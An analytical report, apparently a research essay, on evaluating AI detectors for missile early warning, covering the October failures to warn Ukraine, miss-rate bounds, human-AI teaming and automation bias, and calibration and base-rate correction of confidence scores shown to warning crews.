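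The second attack was much larger and included 39 ballistic missiles. Raufoglu's *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* dates them to 13 October, while CBS News counts them in the night that ended on 14 October. The barrage probably ran past midnight, since UA.NEWS's *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) mentions a strike on Kyiv on the evening of the 13th. CBS News's sources said the warnings seemed to be working again for a wave at about 3 a.m.

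On 18 October Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine was receiving American intelligence again. Hours later, Russia fired at Kyiv in two waves. *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that no warning preceded the first wave. Ukraine's air force said that data arrived before the second. But several channels that monitor Russian launches claimed that the United States had warned Ukraine in time, so it is disputed whether the first wave came without warning.

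Officials have offered several incompatible explanations for the missing warnings.

The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 19 October that a software glitch had affected Ukraine's early-warning system a few nights earlier and that US European Command was dealing with it. He said he did not know what had happened the night before he spoke. He rejected Zelenskyy's account of three days without intelligence, saying "There was no pause". Fakti.bg's *Marco Rubio*, which gives the fullest account of these remarks, adds that Washington had not explained whether the fault was fixed or had affected the latest attack. According to Minval Politika's *Рубио рассказал, почему США не предупреждают Украину о ракетных ударах*, European Command had examined the matter and prepared a report. Radio Svoboda's *Рубіо назвав «обурливою» заяву про те, що США навмисно не попередили Україну* reports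 that Rubio later called it outrageous to claim that the United States had deliberately withheld warnings.

American officials had told Ukrainians something different the week before. A senior Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that the Americans "just didn't see (the launch)", which he called a weak excuse. Others heard that bad weather was to blame, according to UNN's *The US did not inform Ukraine about the strike on Kyiv*, which summarises a Politico story. Kurt Volker, a former US envoy for Ukraine, told Raufoglu he had heard that cloud hid the launch from the satellites, but he could not verify it.

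Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn*, a Vietnamese news article, reports a broader admission by American intelligence that its network can't guarantee complete accuracy and has missed Russian launches before. The article names no official or document and gives no number. Ukrainian statements support the claim of earlier misses. Zelenskyy's adviser Sergey Beskrestnov wrote on the night of the first attack that partners had failed to record S-400 launches before. The air force's spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, also said it was not the first case, according to UNIAN's *Чому Україна не отримала від США попередження про запуск ракет РФ*.

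The last possibility is that Washington withheld the warnings. It had threatened to end intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites, and the first lapse came within days. Ukraine's foreign minister said intelligence sharing was continuing, and the Kyiv Independent found no evidence of a deliberate decision.

A tester has to choose between these explanations, because they put the error in different places:

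| Explanation | Where the error is | What one would expect to see | Fit with October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hid the launch | raw detection | misses in bad weather, mostly of small missiles | good for five missiles on the 12th, poor for a large barrage at two cities |
| Software fault | attack report | no reports of any launch until the repair | good for 12 to 14 October, but the 19th needs a second fault |
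| Deliberate withholding | none in the detector | gaps that follow political events | plausible on timing, without direct evidence |

The first two explanations could both be true, on different nights. Cloud could plausibly impair detection of the S-400, an air defence missile that Russia also fires at cities. Its motor is small and burns briefly, so a satellite has fewer chances to see it than to see a Scud. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher in Norway, told the Kyiv Independent that dense and unusually high cloud could make detection harder, though he considers the system extremely reliable in general.

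A software fault and a deliberate cut-off would look the same from Kyiv. Only the system's logs could distinguish them, by showing whether satellite reports existed that never reached Ukraine. European Command's report presumably draws on such logs. If it were published whether those satellite reports existed, outsiders would learn more from that than from all the statements so far.

The war in Ukraine also shows that a second type of sensor helps little if it detects missiles too late. Valeriy Romanenko, another aviation expert, told UNIAN that an S-400 missile climbs no higher than 15 to 20 km, so ground radar picks it up only near its target. When no satellite warning came, radar did not reveal the missed detection until the missiles had almost reached their targets. Europe has no ready replacement for the American satellite data, according to The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with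 Starlink and US satellite data* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned detector caused any of the failures. Raufoglu mentions that Ukraine has begun integrating an AI model, developed with NATO, that predicts Russian drone strikes, but drones are a different problem from missiles.

### Turning a war log into a bound

The October figures are not yet enough to calculate a miss rate. Russia fired about 60 ballistic missiles in the disputed attacks: five on 12 October, 39 in the second attack and, by the Associated Press count, 16 on the 19th. Nobody has said how many of the 39 came before the warnings returned, or how many of the 16 were in the first wave, so the number of missiles without a warning could be anywhere from 7 to 58.

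Counting waves works better. There were at least five, and according to the air force, three came without warning, which gives a 95% interval for the miss rate of 15% to 95%. If the monitoring channels are right about the 19th, two of the five came without warning and the interval is 5% to 85%. Neither is a fair estimate for the whole war, since reporters wrote about that week only because the warnings failed. Strikes that arrive before the sirens are uncommon in Kyiv, though there have been several since 2022.

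A full log would be far more useful. An invented example covers 600 launches over 120 nights. Thirty are S-400s, and the other 570 are missiles designed as ballistic missiles. Six launches, all of them S-400s, come without a timely warning, on three different nights.

| What one counts | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All launches together | 6 of 600 | 2% |
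| Purpose-built ballistic missiles | 0 of 570 | 0.5% |
| S-400s | 6 of 30 | 36% |
| Nights with at least one launch | 3 of 120 | 6% |

The second row shows the benefit of collecting hundreds of launches. A government with this log could say with some confidence that its satellites and relays miss fewer than 1 in 200 purpose-built ballistic missiles fired from western Russia. A press office would quote the first row, but that figure would be wrong for both groups. If the misses come from software faults that last a whole night, launches on the same night aren't independent and only the last row is reliable.

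Debris, craters and Ukrainian radar would supply most of the separate list of launches, but they leave out missiles that failed early. In March 2022 American officials estimated that some of Russia's precision-guided missiles failed up to 60% of the time, according to RMF24's *Reuters o pociskach używanych przez Rosję*, a summary of a Reuters story. A satellite should detect a missile that fails half a minute after launch like any other. A list of arrivals would omit that missile, so a tester would lose a valid trial and might score a correct detection as a false alarm.

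Each entry should also record when the warning reached the people in danger, who have about five minutes at most.

### Why interception figures don't measure warning

Governments publish interception rates much more readily than warning records. Israel's military claimed that it and its allies stopped 99% of the threats in April 2024, and it put the figure for ballistic missiles in June 2025 at 86%. These rates don't measure warning accuracy, because a missile can get through after a perfect warning, and a battery can use its own radar to shoot down a missile that the satellites missed.

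The Gulf War shows that missile detection and interception rates can differ widely. The satellites reportedly detected every Scud. The US Army at first claimed that Patriot had stopped nearly all the Scuds it engaged, then lowered the claim to 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. Congress's auditors found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. These lower figures have no bearing on how well the satellites performed.

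Interception rates also use different denominators. The 99% figure from April 2024 included drones and cruise missiles, which are slower than ballistic missiles and easier to hit. Israel lets some missiles fall on open ground without firing at them, and analysts can choose whether to count these in the total.

Warning and interception performance affect each other. With satellite warning, a Patriot crew knows which direction to expect a missile from. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026) cites Romanenko's view that late warnings make Ukraine use up more interceptors. A fall in the interception rate might therefore point to worse warning, but it might equally come from missiles that are harder to intercept even after radar has found them. In October 2025, Ihnat said that Russian missiles that swerve on approach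 make it harder for Patriot to calculate the point of impact with its interceptor, according to iDNES.cz's *Iskandery vyzrály na ukrajinské Patrioty. Navádí ruské údery čínské satelity?*.

Sometimes a missile gets through because the radar didn't detect it. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in July 2025 that Patriot radars had failed to detect Russian missiles in recent months, according to Mail.ru's *Российские ракеты усложняют работу ПВО Patriot на Украине, пишет WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Published interception rates don't distinguish these missiles from ones that were detected but not intercepted.

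### What doesn't carry over to nuclear warning

| Condition | In these wars | In nuclear warning | Likely effect of using the combat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | tens to about 2,000 km | often 8,000 km or more | overstates misses, since big missiles burn longer and brighter |
| Launch areas | mostly known in advance | includes submarines in unknown places | understates misses |
| Expectation | crews expect attacks, sometimes that night | none for decades | understates misses, and makes alarms look more trustworthy |
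| Cost of a needless warning | minutes or hours in a shelter | possibly a nuclear war | hides how many false alarms a low threshold produces |
| Records of false alerts | patchy or unpublished | essential | leaves the false alarm rate unknown |

The detection rate measured in conventional wars could be too low for some nuclear launches and too high for others, so adding a safety margin can't correct it. An intercontinental missile should be easier for a satellite to detect than an S-400. But a missile launched from an unexpected patch of ocean may be harder to detect with a learned filter trained only on launches from a few dozen known sites, because the filter can lower its false alarm rate by treating signals from anywhere else as clutter.

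How strongly an attack is expected makes the biggest difference, because it reflects the base rate. If an alarm is 100 times as likely with a launch as without one, and a launch in a given ten minutes is as likely as not, the alarm has a 99% chance of being real. If nuclear attacks happen once in 1,000 years on average, the same alarm in an ordinary year has about a 1 in 530,000 chance of being real.

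Ukrainians accept many unnecessary alerts. The whole country goes on alert when a Russian MiG-31 that can carry the Kinzhal ballistic missile takes off, though most of those flights end without a launch. This is sensible because losing sleep to false alarms is better than missing a missile that could kill people. But a low miss rate in Ukraine comes partly from an alert threshold that would give a president too many false alarms. To tell how much the threshold contributes, a tester needs records of the needless alerts as well as the detections.

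The wars also do not test the later stages of nuclear warning. Operators can sound an air raid siren without holding a conference or waiting for two kinds of sensor to agree. A system that warns the public directly therefore has no equivalent of the mistakes at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 that reached a threat assessment conference. The missile attacks also left the warning satellites undamaged, whereas a nuclear attack might begin by damaging them.

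### The best test available, or practice for another task?

There is a strong case for using combat data to measure missed detections, because it includes hundreds of launches by an actual enemy. War also exposes faults that planners didn't think to look for. Nobody had designed a test in which a Patriot computer ran for 100 hours, and no simulation of plumes would include a relay that stops transmitting for three days. The October failures, whatever caused them, are the kind of event that earlier tests in this field would miss. A developer would find it hard to justify using only simulated launches when real ones are available.

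However, a good combat record can create unwarranted confidence in how a system would perform a different job. Patriot is the clearest example. Its makers and crews had prepared for large missile attacks, and in 2003 it engaged all nine ballistic missiles. But there were thousands of friendly aircraft in the sky for each missile, and the habits and settings that helped Patriot engage the missiles also contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen. The mismatch between expected and actual threats is many times worse in nuclear warning. A detector trained on war-zone recordings, which are full of launches, would learn to expect launches far more often than they occur in nuclear warning.

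Both arguments seem right to a point, but about different errors. Combat can reveal that a detector misses launches, and for well-recorded missile types it can put a useful upper limit on how often. It provides very little evidence about whether false alarms are as rare as nuclear warning requires. Even the war in Ukraine, at about four and a half years, is so short that a record with no false attack reports would only show that they occur less than once every 18 months on average.

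Combat recordings should therefore be grounds for rejecting a warning system, but not enough to approve one. If a new filter discards real launches from Ukrainian or Israeli recordings, that is reason enough to keep it out of service. If it keeps them all, the developer still has to run it at the same threshold on years of data from quiet periods and report both results together.

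## Comparing AI with older systems and human analysts

A new filter could retain every launch in the combat recordings, raise no false alarms in years of ordinary data, and still be no better than what a government already has. A tester could check this by measuring the performance of four arrangements: the older software alone, the crew alone, the crew with the older software, and the crew with AI. A government deciding whether to install the AI needs to compare the last two, because it is choosing between them.

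### Choosing the baseline

The cheapest test leaves the crew out and runs both programs on recorded data. The result can mislead badly if crews treat the two programs' reports differently. In this invented case, crews have learned to check the older software but mostly believe the AI:

| Arrangement | False attack reports in ten years | Share the crew accepts | False reports the crew accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
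| Crew with the older software | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Crew with AI | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

A tester who compared only the programs would report an 80% improvement, yet slightly more false reports get past the crew than before.

A crew working without software isn't a realistic alternative. At more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, officers would have to judge one every six or seven minutes from raw sensor data. Their unaided skill is still worth measuring because they would have to rely on it when the software fails.

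A trial with crews may measure something temporary, because officers who are wary of a tool after three weeks may depend on it a year later. There is some evidence from medicine that people do change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes research by Budzyń and colleagues on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

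The objection is a good reason to distrust a short trial, but not a reason to compare the programs alone, since that ignores adaptation altogether. To address it, the tester can keep measuring, leaving some crews on the older software for the first year and giving both groups new staged events every few months. A few sessions with the AI switched off would show whether crews are losing the skill they would need if it failed.

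### Counting only the disagreements

When the old and new systems can run on the same events, the tester should pair their results event by event. Suppose both run on 10,000 clutter events, none of them a missile, and disagree on 50. The events on which they agree don't help decide which system is better. Of the other 50, the new system clears 40 that the old one flagged and flags 10 that the old one cleared.

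If the two systems were equally good on clutter, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 is then

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{50}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50}\approx 0.000024$$

or about 1 in 42,000. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The new system is almost certainly better on this kind of clutter, and it flags 30 fewer events in 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 44.

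The events on which the systems agree don't affect the test, but they change how large the improvement looks. A cut of 30 false flags is 15% if the old system flagged 200 events in all, but 60% if it flagged only 50.

The tester could easily have missed the difference by running each system on a different set of events. Suppose the old system had flagged 200 of 10,000 events and the new system 170 of a different 10,000. If both systems flagged events at the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

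The test assumes that the disagreements are independent. If the 40 events came from five forest fires and the 10 from three, the independent disagreements split only 5 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 73% of the time.

All 10,000 events were clutter, so these data don't measure how well either system detects attacks. A switched-off system would have outperformed the old one on this test, avoiding all 200 of its false alarms and making no errors of its own. The new system's advantage could come from a stricter threshold alone, as could Northrop Grumman's 80% cut in false tracks.

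The tester therefore needs a second paired test on launches, to check whether any loss in detection is acceptably small. Suppose that the new system misses four of 299 launches that the old one detected, and detects none that the old one missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split this uneven would have a 12.5% chance of arising, which people often report as "no significant difference". But the same record is consistent with the new system losing up to 3% of the launches that the old one catches. The tester should decide beforehand on the largest acceptable loss and require the upper bound on the loss to fall below it.

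Paired comparisons are harder with crews than with software, because an officer who has judged an event once will remember it. For each event, the tester can give half the crews the older software and the other half AI, then swap the groups for the next event. Ten crews judging 30 events each do not provide 300 independent trials, because a crew that readily accepts false alarms on one event is likely to do so on others.

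### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the combination appears to help therefore depends on which comparison is reported.

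Whether people improve on an AI's accuracy depends largely on which is more accurate alone. In one set of experiments with the same AI accuracy and screen layout, people alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, a warning crew could improve on the software's judgement about whether an attack makes sense politically, but would probably make its sorting of infrared clutter worse.

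In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a warning crew would. In most other ways the studies don't resemble missile warning, because the participants were often online workers or students making low-stakes choices. Neither baseline quite fits missile warning, because the crews already have software.

Two experiments from 2026 point in different directions:

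- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people and AI on 952 questions. The AI was 19 percentage points ahead on average, and the best ways of combining the two beat the AI alone by only about 0.3 points, or three questions.
- *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gave people a stock-ordering task. Those who worked with AI scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of people and AI working separately, a gain of about 10%.

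The stock-ordering experiment is the more useful model for a tester. Its "human-only" group already had recommendations from a conventional planning program, so the experiment roughly compared a crew using older software with a crew using AI. However, the task is very different from missile warning. People who order stock soon learn whether they ordered too much, whereas a warning crew almost never finds out how it would have handled an attack.

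### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a crew to accept a false alarm, or to overlook a real attack because the software gave no warning.

The best evidence on military people comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly. They then received advice, randomly set to be right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

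Those percentages seem to include trials with correct advice. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is probably much too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

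Cadets also changed their answer more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Crews would ideally do the same, provided that the claim about testing is true.

It is less clear whether training made the difference. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets were surveyed. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds, although the adjusted estimates account for their better performance. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

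The cadets were under even more time pressure than a warning crew, but they could see the evidence, and the advice they received was wrong about half the time. A crew would get advice that was almost always right and might be unable to check it. The experiment also couldn't measure failures to act when the machine gave no alert, which is the form of automation bias that causes missed detections.

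The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because they count switches to both right and wrong advice. Still, they suggest that a short introductory course on AI might be worse for a crew than none.

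An undergraduate thesis by Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, comes closer to missile warning. Its 113 participants played the part of American decision-makers in five crises with North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to strike first. In the last crisis the indicators looked calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike:

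| What participants had seen in the earlier crises | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that was reliable every time | 31.4% |
| An AI that had failed badly once | 9.1% |

The groups were small. The percentages fit 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people, so the 31.4% has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 49%. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so people may have deferred to the advice because it was confident, not because it came from a machine. Tao lists reasons why real officials might do better, such as taking more care when the stakes are real, or worse, such as stress and years of good experience with the tool.

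Laboratory research supports the concern about good experience with a system. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people watching an automated system are more likely to become complacent when it is highly reliable. In one experiment, participants caught a larger share of the system's failures when it failed more often, but still a smaller share than people doing the job by hand. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 laboratory study, found that people rely on an aid more when the task is hard. In a crisis, operators would be using a trusted tool on a hard task.

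The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort. This is a reason to keep a warning crew's separate satellite and radar feeds on the main display instead of behind a menu.

### Are the humans the safeguard?

People dismissed every publicly known serious false alarm, and many writers conclude that people are the real protection against accidental war. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) makes this case with the examples of Petrov and the American general Leonard Perroots. In 1983, during a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, Perroots recommended against raising US readiness although parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. A presidential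 advisory board later called his recommendation "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision".

These cases are evidence that people can reject false alarms, but a crew that dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have the same record. No crew has ever faced a nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows how often people relying on the same instincts as Petrov and Perroots would dismiss a warning of a real attack.

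Human analysts may miss attacks because attacks are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label data miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. In one experiment where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half, and pooling more people's judgements didn't help. If each person independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote of five people misses 59%. By the same logic, a conference of officials who all consider an attack unlikely could be worse at recognising one than a single officer. These results may not apply to warning crews, who are trained and who see attacks far more often in exercises than in real life.

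People can also overrule a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

Better software weakens the human safeguard because crews get less practice. Suppose a detector raises one false attack report in 1,900 years and five crews share the watch. An officer who serves for three years then has about a 1 in 3,200 chance of being on duty for a false report. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years, tend to trust them too much. A government therefore can't add the new software's reliability to the crews' past record, because those crews had frequent reasons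 to doubt their equipment.

Horowitz (2026) thinks automation bias may decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That is plausible if they have used many tools, including some bad ones, but years of using one tool that never fails would probably increase it.

Staging failures would supply the missing practice, and Tao's result suggests that even one can help. But Tao's final crisis tested only a warning that the other evidence contradicted, so it can't show whether people who had learned to doubt the AI would also doubt a true warning. Medical evidence suggests that reducing automation bias can have this side effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI withheld uncertain predictions from clinicians, overreliance did less harm but the clinicians missed more cases. Training should therefore include staged attacks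 as well as staged false alarms, and measure errors on both.

### Could AI lower both errors?

Supporters of AI argue that it could reduce false alarms and missed detections at the same time. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the argument that AI can process far more data in a few minutes than people can. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who is wary of AI in nuclear decisions, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that it might improve early warning and that people "are and will forever remain highly fallible".

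In principle, a more accurate detector can reduce both false alarms and missed detections, unlike a change of threshold. The West Point result is also encouraging because it shows that automation bias varies between groups and may respond to training.

Schwartz and Horowitz illustrate the problem of biased data with VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its bias contributed to the 1983 nuclear alert that Perroots chose not to answer. A modern system could process much more data and still reflect its builders' assumptions about what an attack would look like. Paired tests on recorded events wouldn't reveal this if the same people chose the events.

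Sankaran proposes a narrower role for AI, as an adviser trained on past false alerts to look for evidence that an alert is false. The known serious false alerts are few and had very different causes, so it might not recognise the next one. Suppose its advice led crews to dismiss 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones. For the detector in the worked example in an ordinary year, the chance that a remaining alarm was real would rise from 1 in 530 to about 1 in 60. But one real attack in ten would go unreported. The AI would therefore also need testing on staged attacks, because a trial with only false alarms would not reveal these misses.

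## Giving warning crews confidence figures they can use

The obvious way for an AI adviser to report its judgement to the crew is as a percentage. In its 2026 solicitation, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for alerts with confidence scores. Such scores are easy to misread, because software can legitimately show 99% for an alarm that has only a 1 in 530,000 chance of being real.

### Scores and calibration

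A typical learned detector adds up its evidence into a raw score *z*, which can be any number, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula doesn't ensure that 95% of the events scored 0.95 are launches, even though the score looks like a probability. Training pushes the scores of the training examples towards 0 or 1. In a large model, this can continue after the model has stopped getting better at telling launches from clutter, which makes its scores on new events too extreme.

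A detector is calibrated if about 70% of the events it scores at 70% are real launches, and likewise for other scores. To check this, the tester groups test events by score and calculates the share of launches in each group. On a plot of that share against the score, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident detector's points lie below the diagonal at high scores and above it at low ones.

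The Brier score puts the result into one number. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a launch as 1 and no launch as 0. A perfect detector gets 0, and one that always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here is an invented test on 300 events, half of them launches:

| Score | Events | Launches | Brier score as given | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
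| 95% | 100 | 80 | 0.1825 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 0.1825 | 0.16 |
| All | 300 | 150 | 0.205 | 0.19 |

The correction in the last column is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one constant chosen on held-out events. A constant of about 2.1 turns 95% into 80% and 5% into 20%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Overconfidence accounted for only 0.015 of the original 0.205. The rest remains because this detector isn't very good at separating launches from clutter. Dividing by a constant keeps the events in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change and the detector catches no more launches. The method also assumes that the same constant suits the extreme scores, where a warning threshold would lie.

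Like accuracy, the Brier score on real data can favor a system that never warns of an attack, because attacks are so rare. With one attack in 1,000 years, a system that always answers 0% scores about 0.00000002. The detector in the worked example, if it assigns 99% to each of its alarms, scores about 0.00001, which is 500 times worse. Testers should therefore calculate the score separately for launches and for quiet periods.

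### A guarantee that leaves out the attacks

Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a list of plausible answers, which may be "attack", "no attack" or both. The tester runs the model on events that were not used to train it and records the score it gives the correct answer for each event. The tester then picks a cut-off that at least 99% of those scores pass (slightly more, to allow for the limited sample). For a new event, the software lists every answer whose score passes the cut-off. The list will contain the correct answer at least 99% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated, provided that new events come from the same mix as the test events.

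That 99% is an average over all events, so it is nearly useless when one kind of event almost never happens. Software that always listed "no attack" as the only possibility would be right in 99.999998% of the example detector's decisions.

The tester can repair this by setting the cut-off for "attack" from launches alone. If the cut-off equals the lowest score among 299 stored launches, the software will leave "attack" off the list for about 1 in 300 further launches on average. The true rate depends on which launches were stored, and there is a 5% chance that it is above 1%. Detecting 299 launches without a miss would support the same bound, and in both cases the bound covers only launches like the ones used. A list containing only "attack" means that the event didn't look like the stored clutter, not that an attack is likely.

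### Correcting for the real base rate

Calibration holds only for the mix of events in the test. Suppose that a detector is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half launches and gives an alarm 99%. To find the chance of attack in service, one converts the score to odds and corrects them:

$$\text{odds in service}=\text{odds on the test}\times\frac{\text{prior odds in service}}{\text{prior odds in the test set}}$$

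The score corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that an attack is under way, based on a test set in which the prior odds are 1 to 1. If one attack is expected every 1,000 years, the prior odds in any ten minutes are 1 to about 53 million. Multiplying the score's odds by these prior odds gives corrected odds of 99 to 53 million, or about 1 to 530,000.

| Score on the half-launch test | Chance of attack in an ordinary year | Chance in a 13-day crisis with a 1% chance of attack |
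|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 5,300 | 5% |
| 99.999% | 1 in 530 | 35% |
| 99.99999% | 16% | 98% |

A display that rounded to whole percentages would show the last three rows as 100%.

The prior also has to be in the right unit, which is per event if the half without launches came from the 6,500 potential missile events that personnel track each month. The prior is then about 1 in 78 million, and the 99% figure becomes 1 in 790,000.

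### Reporting the strength of the evidence

The software could instead report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the commander. The commander can't read a plume but can take account of political tension, which the detector can't measure. This also keeps the commander from counting tension twice, which could happen if the software had already raised its score because of a crisis.

Working in powers of ten reduces the calculation to a short addition. An alarm at 100,000 to 1 scores 5, and the commander's prior scores about −7.7 in an ordinary year and −5.3 in the example crisis. A total above zero means the alarm is more likely true than false. In an ordinary year the total is −2.7, which is the same 1 in 530 chance as before that the alarm is true. In the crisis it is −0.3, which is a 35% chance.

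A tired officer could misread "100,000 to 1" as the odds of an attack. I also would not expect anyone to choose a sensible prior at three in the morning. It is safer for staff to agree on two or three priors beforehand and for the display to show the chance of attack under each.

### The scores nobody can check

Only real attacks can show whether a stated 90% chance of attack is accurate, and there have been none. Even a claim that an alarm has a 1 in 530 chance of being real is hard to check, because we would expect only about one real attack in 1,000 years of alarms. A test set can supply many high-confidence cases, but these are simulated attacks and test launches.

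Testers can partly check the likelihood ratio, because its denominator, the false alarm probability, can be measured in quiet periods. A detector that makes a decision every ten minutes makes about 526,000 in ten years. If none of them produces an alarm, testers can be 95% confident that the false alarm probability is below 5.7 in a million. For a detector that catches nearly every attack, this supports a ratio of at most about 175,000 to 1. Designers should cap the displayed figure at that level, whatever the model's score. With that cap, one sensor in an ordinary year could show at most about a 1 in 300 chance of attack.

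Confidence figures become less reliable when inputs differ from the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data that they had made progressively less like the training data. Calibration got worse with every method as the change grew, and temperature scaling fitted on the original data worked poorly on the altered data. Averaging several separately trained models held up best. That work is seven years old and did not involve missile data, but the mechanism would be the same. If unusual cloud made false alarms ten times as frequent, every displayed ratio would be ten times too high, and the screen would show no sign of the error. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a model trained too heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. When a check detects unfamiliar inputs, the display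 should therefore remove the number or at least mark it as unsupported.

### What NORAD's words required

NORAD has reported its assessments in words. When false missiles appeared on 6 June 1980, it "assessed no confidence" in the displays, according to a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, and further alert measures stopped. In Marsh's 1985 account, NORAD's commander took about 30 seconds to state high or low confidence. High confidence required confirmation by more than one type of sensor and led to a missile attack conference with the president. Barrett and colleagues describe the same two levels.

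*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a different account. It adds a medium confidence level and says that teams at both NORAD and Strategic Command report before radar can detect the missiles. In that account, an initial "high" for an intercontinental attack can't mean that satellites and radar agree. The requirement may have changed since 1985, or intelligence may count as the second source, as in the two-of-three rule.

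None of these accounts defines the words with a number. Under Marsh's definition, a high-confidence report from the pair of detectors in the worked example would, in an ordinary year, mean a 99.5% chance of attack if their errors were independent, but a 16% chance if 1% of their false alarms had a common cause.

The words also fail to distinguish the soundness of the data from the likelihood of an attack. "No confidence" on 6 June was a judgment about the data. When a radar reported a missile off Oregon with high confidence in October 1979, the confidence applied to the radar's own track. An officer can also be sure of a launch but unsure of its size. Marsh notes that one launch may appear as two if satellites and radar place it in different positions, and that four or five missiles with debris can look like 30.

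American intelligence reports use their own confidence scale of high, moderate and low. National Intelligence University's *Probability Judgments and Confidence Levels* treats these levels as separate from analysts' probability judgements and finds that agencies have applied them inconsistently. A commander could receive "moderate confidence" from analysts and "medium confidence" from a warning crew and wrongly assume they mean the same thing.

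Official procedure leaves little room for expressing doubt. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which may since have been replaced. The instruction requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous". For short-range missiles in a war zone, it accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, under a policy called assured warning. Yet according to the same instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes thinks it is often misleading, if not delusional, to design procedures around unambiguous information. He is right that the word is misleading, though Strategic Command may have meant it as a standard to aim at. Both policies rely on the same satellites, so each alert should be labelled with the standard it met.

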